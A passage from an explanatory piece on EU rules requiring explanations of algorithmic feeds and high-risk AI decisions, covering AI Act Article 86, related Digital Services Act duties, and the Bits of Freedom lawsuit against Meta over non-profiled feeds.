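Article 86 of the AI Act creates another right to an explanation. It applies when an organisation uses the output of certain high-risk AI systems to make a decision that significantly affects someone, and that person believes the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The list of high-risk uses does not include social feeds, although the European Parliament proposed in 2023 to add the recommenders of very large social platforms.

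The high-risk list includes systems that schools and universities use to evaluate learning outcomes, even when the purpose is to steer a student's learning. A tutoring program could therefore be high-risk, unlike a puzzle game. Choosing a student's next exercise might still be too minor for Article 86 to apply, but the case would be much stronger for a decision that the student must repeat a course.

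Article 86 was due to apply from August 2, 2026, along with most of the Act. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for the listed high-risk uses to December 2, 2027, and those for AI in regulated products to August 2, 2028. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, but it applies only to systems that count as high-risk, so it will probably have little practical effect before the end of 2027.

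| Rule | Where it applies | What the company must provide |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act, Article 27 | Online platforms, except small ones | Main ranking criteria, and easy access to any options |
| Digital Services Act, Article 38 | Very large platforms and search engines | A version without profiling |
| Data protection law, after C-203/22 | Automated decisions with significant effects | An intelligible account of how it used the person's data |
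| AI Act, Article 86 | Significant decisions using listed high-risk systems | The system's role and the decision's main elements |

None of these rules requires an interpretable model. The closest is Article 13 of the AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret their output. It doesn't specify a type of model, and a provider could try to comply with good documentation and post-hoc explanations. An interpretable model would make several of these duties easier to meet, because the company could take its explanation directly from the model instead of defending an approximation. For an ordinary social feed, the duties are too general for that advantage to matter much.

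### Bits of Freedom against Meta

Bits of Freedom, a Dutch campaign group, brought the clearest test of the rules on feeds when it sued Meta in September 2025 under Articles 25, 27 and 38 of the Digital Services Act (DSA Observatory, 2026). Facebook and Instagram had feeds that didn't use profiling, but the group complained that users had trouble finding them and that the apps didn't keep their choice of feed.

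In October the Amsterdam District Court ruled in summary proceedings, a fast procedure for provisional orders, that Meta had breached Article 27 by failing to make the option directly and easily accessible. Article 25 bans dark patterns, which are designs that manipulate users or interfere with their choices. According to the law firm Kienhuis Legal, the court also held that automatically undoing a user's choice was such a pattern. CADE's *Amsterdam court orders Meta to make no-profiling feeds easy to choose* reports that Meta must let Dutch users easily select a feed without profiling and keep it selected until they change it.

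Meta appealed, and the appeal court temporarily suspended enforcement. Meta changed its interface for Dutch users in January 2026 and withdrew most of its appeal. On March 10 the court upheld the order and raised the maximum penalty from €5 million to €10 million, according to MLex's *Meta faces higher penalty cap in Dutch ruling over non-profiled feeds* (2026).

The case concerned users' control over their feeds, and Meta could obey the order without revealing anything new about how its profiled feed works. A judge can check whether a setting persists by selecting the chronological feed, closing the app and reopening it. It is much harder to judge whether "we show you posts you may find interesting" adequately explains a neural network, because that requires a standard for how much detail is enough, and the DSA Observatory notes that regulators have given little clear guidance in this area.

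The European Commission, which supervises the largest platforms, can require them to explain the design, logic and testing of their recommenders to its staff, who have more time and expertise than a user reading a feed. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million over its paid check marks, advertising archive and restrictions on researchers' access to data, not over its recommender. The following month it extended an open investigation of X to cover the risks of ranking posts with a system built on Grok.
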